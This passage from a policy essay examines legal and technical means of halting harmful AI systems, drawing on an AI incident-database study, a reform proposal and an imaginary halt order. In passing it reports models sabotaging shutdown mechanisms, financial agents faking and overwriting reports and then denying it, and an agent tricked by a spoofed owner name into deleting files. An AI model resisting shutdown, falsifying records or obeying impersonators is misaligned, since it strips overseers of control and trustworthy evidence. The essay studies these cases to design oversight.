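Most of the powers over AI in the table are new or only proposed, so they offer little evidence of what usually happens when AI does harm. Perez's study of the AI Incident Database gives a wider view. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, maintains this public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which is modelled on aviation accident registers.

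The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400. Neither model could see the other's answers. For each incident, they judged whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Dropping 187 incidents in which AI was incidental left 1,213.

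| Question | Same answer from both models | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI central to the harm? | 91 percent | 0.47 |
| What stopped the system? | 80 percent | 0.46 |
| Was a stop feasible? | 60 percent | 0.32 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It equals (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. By these figures, chance would produce about 63 percent agreement on what stopped the system, because most incidents fall into one category, "no stop". The score for feasibility is more worrying, because chance agreement there is only about 41 percent and the models' agreement was still not far above it.

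Perez settled disagreements under rules fixed in advance and decided many of the hardest cases personally. Cases that neither method resolved counted against the article's argument.

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. People and institutions were behind most of the 241 stops:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by the developer or another private organisation | 76 |
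| A government agency's order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

The 80 percent figure should be read with care, because a withdrawal after the harm was over did not count as a stop. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky, and the driver died. No regulator could have ordered a halt in time. In some of the 972 incidents, therefore, the harm was over before anyone could have intervened, and better legal powers would not have changed the outcome.

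The coders found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing. Legal authority was missing in 506 of these cases and technology in 126, but the balance depends heavily on the kind of harm and system:

| Group of incidents | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
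|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Informational harm, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic systems, across all kinds of harm | 5 | 30 |

American courts used a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Researchers and defendants challenged it for years as inaccurate and racially biased. Courts could have stopped using it, but no institution had the job of reviewing it or the authority to withdraw it.

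The most helpful remedy for deepfakes and biased scoring would be a law that gives somebody authority to act. But authority over robots and agents is of little use until somebody builds the means of stopping them. Among the AI powers in the first table, only the AI Kill Switch Act and California's plan would also require companies to maintain those means.

The overall result depends heavily on one coding rule, which treated harm from deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a legal gap, on the ground that victims mainly lacked a right to have the material removed. This rule appears in both models' reasons for 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting all 249 as technical gaps would cut the legal share from 80 percent to about 41 percent. That would be extreme, since a platform can delete a fake that a victim reports even if it cannot screen every upload. The finding about agents depends less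 on this rule, but it rests on few cases. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked a technical stop, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents.

The database also contains only reported incidents, and a halt that prevented harm would rarely make the news. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the two models had agreed and found that 5 needed correcting, so both models can make the same mistake.

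By this evidence, the Fable shutdown and the Hugging Face attack, both after the May 2026 cut-off, are unusual because somebody intervened. People stopped agentic systems more often than ordinary tools, but still in only 32 percent of 120 incidents. Perez found only two systems that resisted a stop: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it in 2025.

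### Political misuse and rivals' complaints

A government that can halt an AI system can use that power against a company it dislikes. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI contractors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to do so without guarantees that its model Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to *Who's Deciding Where the Bombs Drop in Iran?*, a New Republic article sharply critical of the administration, President Trump told every federal agency the next day to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label officials normally apply to firms they regard as extensions of hostile states.

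This shows that officials can use a security power against an American company within a day of a contract dispute, though it does not prove that the Fable order less than four months later was politically motivated.

Nguyen (2026) argues in *Who May Command?* that a danger remains even if every machine obeys, because the logs, identity checks and off-switches needed to control AI agents would also suit a dictatorship. On this view, no single laboratory, ministry or alliance should control these tools, and whoever does must be open to legal challenge. Nguyen, who leads an organisation promoting its own independent oversight body, does not explain how several parties sharing control would decide in an emergency.

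Two-key authorisation, in which two people must approve a halt, is the simplest way to divide the power. Two members of the same cabinet would offer little protection, because the president can dismiss both. A judge on call would be a better second keyholder, since judges already approve urgent search warrants at night.

If a halt first needed a judge's approval, finding and briefing the judge might take an hour or two, and a judge who wrongly refused would leave a dangerous system running. A reasonable compromise would let one official order a one-day halt and require a judge's approval to extend it. The halt would then start without delay, and one ordered out of spite would last a day instead of eighteen.

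That compromise depends on automatic expiry, which does not delay the initial halt but risks letting the order lapse before officials have gathered enough evidence to renew it. Renewal should require new evidence that the danger continues, because otherwise officials could keep extending the order on the original evidence.

Attackers may try to impersonate a keyholder. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. A company that receives a halt order needs to check the order's digital signature or call a number it already has, which should take a few minutes at most.

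A rival company with no power to order a halt can still do damage by bringing officials alarming evidence about a competitor. Amazon and at least five other companies contacted officials around the time of the Fable order. Officials should consider such reports, because competitors often have the skill to find real flaws. But officials can also publish who supplied the evidence and what interest that company has. They can run the same test on comparable models, as Anthropic did when it found that much weaker ones could reproduce Fable's exploit. This comparison could take hours, so it fits better before an order is renewed than before it is first issued.

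### Secret evidence and the company's own records

Officials will sometimes have good reason to keep evidence secret, for example if it describes a flaw that anyone could exploit. They can still publish within a day what they have halted, what kind of evidence they have and when the order ends, and show a judge the evidence they withhold. Publishing reasons after the order does not delay the halt, though it takes up the time of people still dealing with the emergency.

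Court review protects a company only if it comes soon. Perez recounts the case of hiQ, a data company whose program collected information from LinkedIn. LinkedIn blocked the program, and the two companies fought over this for more than five years. Disputes over blocked AI agents could easily last as long. An emergency law could guarantee a hearing within three days while the halt stays in force.

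The first halt would be no slower, but the judge would have to decide on incomplete evidence. The same judge should hear any later order based on the same facts. Otherwise an agency could replace a blocked order with a similar one, as the Interior Department did with its drilling moratorium in 2010.

Judges and officials also depend on the developer for most of their evidence. Perez points out that under the EU's AI Act, a business using a high-risk system has to judge its dangers against the developer's instructions. An airline does not build its aircraft either, but its own engineers and flight records allow it to argue with the manufacturer. Few hospitals or banks could do the same with an AI developer.

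A regulator may rely on a company's own word that it has obeyed an order. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent, and the order relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied. Outsiders cannot easily confirm that a model is gone, because anyone with access can copy it quickly.

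The AI system may interfere with the evidence as well. Perez cites a test in which financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the original data and denied it. Agents may also interfere with the halt. In more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, researchers led by Jeremy Schlatter found that, to finish a task, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs, even when told to allow the shutdown. These situations were artificial, and the rate of resistance was about 16 percent in a benchmark built from realistic, harmless scenarios. Even the lower rate is too high for anyone to rely on an agent's own report that it has stopped.

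The best protection for the evidence is a copy of the logs that neither the company nor its agents can alter. Sending that copy out continuously does not delay a halt, but copying a machine's working memory does, because the machine has to stay on until responders finish. They can limit the danger by cutting the machine's outside connections first, then copying the memory, then switching it off. The extra minutes may be worth it if investigators would otherwise have no way to find the cause.

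### Hesitation and harm to users

In February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez reports that video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents cannot prove that the campaign worked, and news of the death may have done as much to change riders' behaviour.

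Professionals also hesitate to call a halt. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but research that Perez cites found that they do so in only about 3 percent of such approaches. They have the authority, the means and a clear rule, but they still expect the landing will probably turn out well.

Drills for an AI halt should cover the decision whether to halt as well as the technical steps. An exercise might give a duty official an ambiguous alert, like the one OpenAI's staff received on 27 June, and thirty minutes to respond. Drills take working time, and a live test can disrupt services, but they should make a real halt faster.

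Officials also hesitate because a wrongful halt can do serious harm. Compensation would help those who lose a system they depend on, but it could make officials more cautious if the money came from their own agency's budget. A separate public fund could repay documented losses up to a limit, and recover the money from the developer if the developer's negligence had caused the halt. Nobody would need to calculate the losses before ordering a halt, so the fund need not delay it.

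A partial halt often does the least harm. In 2023, Tesla carried out a federal recall of about two million cars over their Autosteer feature with a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road. Similarly, an overseer might disable one capability of an AI model and keep the rest.

A staged restart also limits the number of people at risk. Access returns first for vetted users or low-risk tasks, then for everyone else if the repair holds. This may keep a safe system restricted for several extra days, but testers may notice a failed repair while few people depend on the system.

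### Perez's reform and the Lawfare questions

Perez's proposed law has two parts. One is meant to make sure that somebody can halt a dangerous system. The other, which Perez compares to adapting to climate change, prepares people for halts that fail or come too late.

Under the first part, companies would have to maintain a way to stop an agent at each of six places: the model, the connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. The agency that oversees the system could order cloud companies and other infrastructure firms to stop a specified activity when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. Each order would state its reasons, set conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless the agency renewed it. The companies would need a shared shutdown plan before deployment because no single company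 controls all six places.

Voluntary cooperation is less dependable. After the Conficker computer worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus firms, internet providers and domain name registries worked together to contain it. A participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

The first part would also give authorities and independent evaluators a legal right to examine developers' evidence. A business using an AI system could see the system's testing records and would report serious incidents to the authority and the developer at the same time. If the business supplied credible evidence that a halt might be necessary, the authority would have to investigate and give a decision, with reasons, by a deadline.

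The second part covers situations in which stopping the agent is not enough:

- Equipment that an agent controls, such as an oven, would have a manual stop that anyone present could use without a password.
- Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service without AI, for example enough to triage patients or authorise payments.
- Some actions would take effect only after a delay, so that a person could cancel a transfer or recover a deleted file.
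- Institutions would keep offline copies of essential records, and individuals could keep their own medical and financial records where no agent could reach them.

These rules would fill most of the blanks in the first table. But Perez gives the emergency power to "the agency charged with oversight" without specifying which agency, and does not say how many days a short period is. The test of serious, imminent harm, like the FRONTIER Act's trigger, would have been hard to meet before the attack on Hugging Face. In such a case, the right to examine evidence could matter more than the power to order a halt.

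Klaassen and Frazier published *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* on the legal website Lawfare on 20 October 2026. Its summary warns that lawmakers want kill switches, but that who pulls the trigger, what it shuts off and when it is justified "remain dangerously unclear". The article cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. The poll helps explain why lawmakers want to act, but it is no help in deciding which official should have the power to order a halt.

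In Perez's outline, the overseeing agency would order a halt to a specified activity wherever companies could stop it, and serious, imminent harm would justify the order. The proposal also covers how a system returns after a halt and how people manage if the halt fails.

The main difference is the phrase "if anyone". Perez assumes that people will have to stop some dangerous systems and that the law should prepare for it. Klaassen and Frazier's title leaves open the possibility that nobody should have the power to stop them.

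The Fable order makes that possibility hard to achieve. If Congress refuses to write a law on halting AI, officials can still use export controls and private pressure, and companies will have no guarantee of a hearing or of an expiry date for a halt.

### An imaginary order, hour by hour

The following case is an illustration. The companies, the fault and the times are all imaginary, and the procedure combines the checks described above.

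| Hours and minutes after the first report | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Two hospital groups discover that their pharmacy agents have exchanged passwords and cancelled orders for medicines. They tell the agents' developer and the national authority at the same time. |
| 0:20 | The hospitals cut off their own agents and order medicines by telephone, as they practised in the spring. |
| 0:50 | The authority's duty official calls both hospitals back on numbers already on file. The developer says that 140 customers use the same agents and cannot tell how far the problem has spread. |
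| 1:30 | The official signs an order that halts these agents for 24 hours. The model they run on stays available to everyone else. |
| 1:45 | Two cloud companies verify the signature and stop the agents from starting new ones. They cut the agents' outside connections, copy their memory and logs to a store that the authority controls, and switch them off. |
| 2:30 | A customer's own records show that some agents are still active. The official extends the order to a third cloud company. |
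| 8:00 | A judge on call reads the evidence, including a secret description of the flaw, and extends the halt to 96 hours. |
| 12:00 | The authority publishes its reasons, the source of the complaint and the time the order ends. |
| 60:00 | At a hearing, the developer shows that the fault lies in a password store that only 30 customers used. The judge lets the other 110 restart. |
| 80:00 | Outside testers cannot reproduce the fault in a repaired version. The two hospital groups restart their agents, with a pharmacist approving each order. |
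| 96:00 | The authority renews the order only for customers who have not installed the repair. |
| Day 30 | The authority publishes a full report, and the 110 customers who never had the fault can claim compensation. |

The official needs ninety minutes to issue the order, mostly to check the report and find out whom it should cover. The judge's approval, the published reasons and the hearing all come after the order, so they do not delay it. Copying the agents' memory keeps the machines running for a few more minutes, but by then the agents cannot reach anything outside.

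The order also wrongly deprives 110 customers of working agents for almost sixty hours. A longer inquiry at the start might have spared them, but the faulty agents could have cancelled more medicines in the meantime. The quick order is the better choice because most of these customers can make up their losses, while a patient who misses a dose may not recover. It would be harder to defend if the 110 included an emergency service that could not operate without its agents.

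If a competitor had invented the reports, the official's calls to the hospitals would probably have exposed the fraud before the order went out. If the calls had missed it, the judge could have caught it at hour eight. Without the judge's approval, the halt would have ended after a day.

The procedure works this quickly only because the hospitals know whose agents they are using. Hugging Face stopped the July attack without knowing whose agents were responsible, so an official with the same powers would not have known whom to send the order to.
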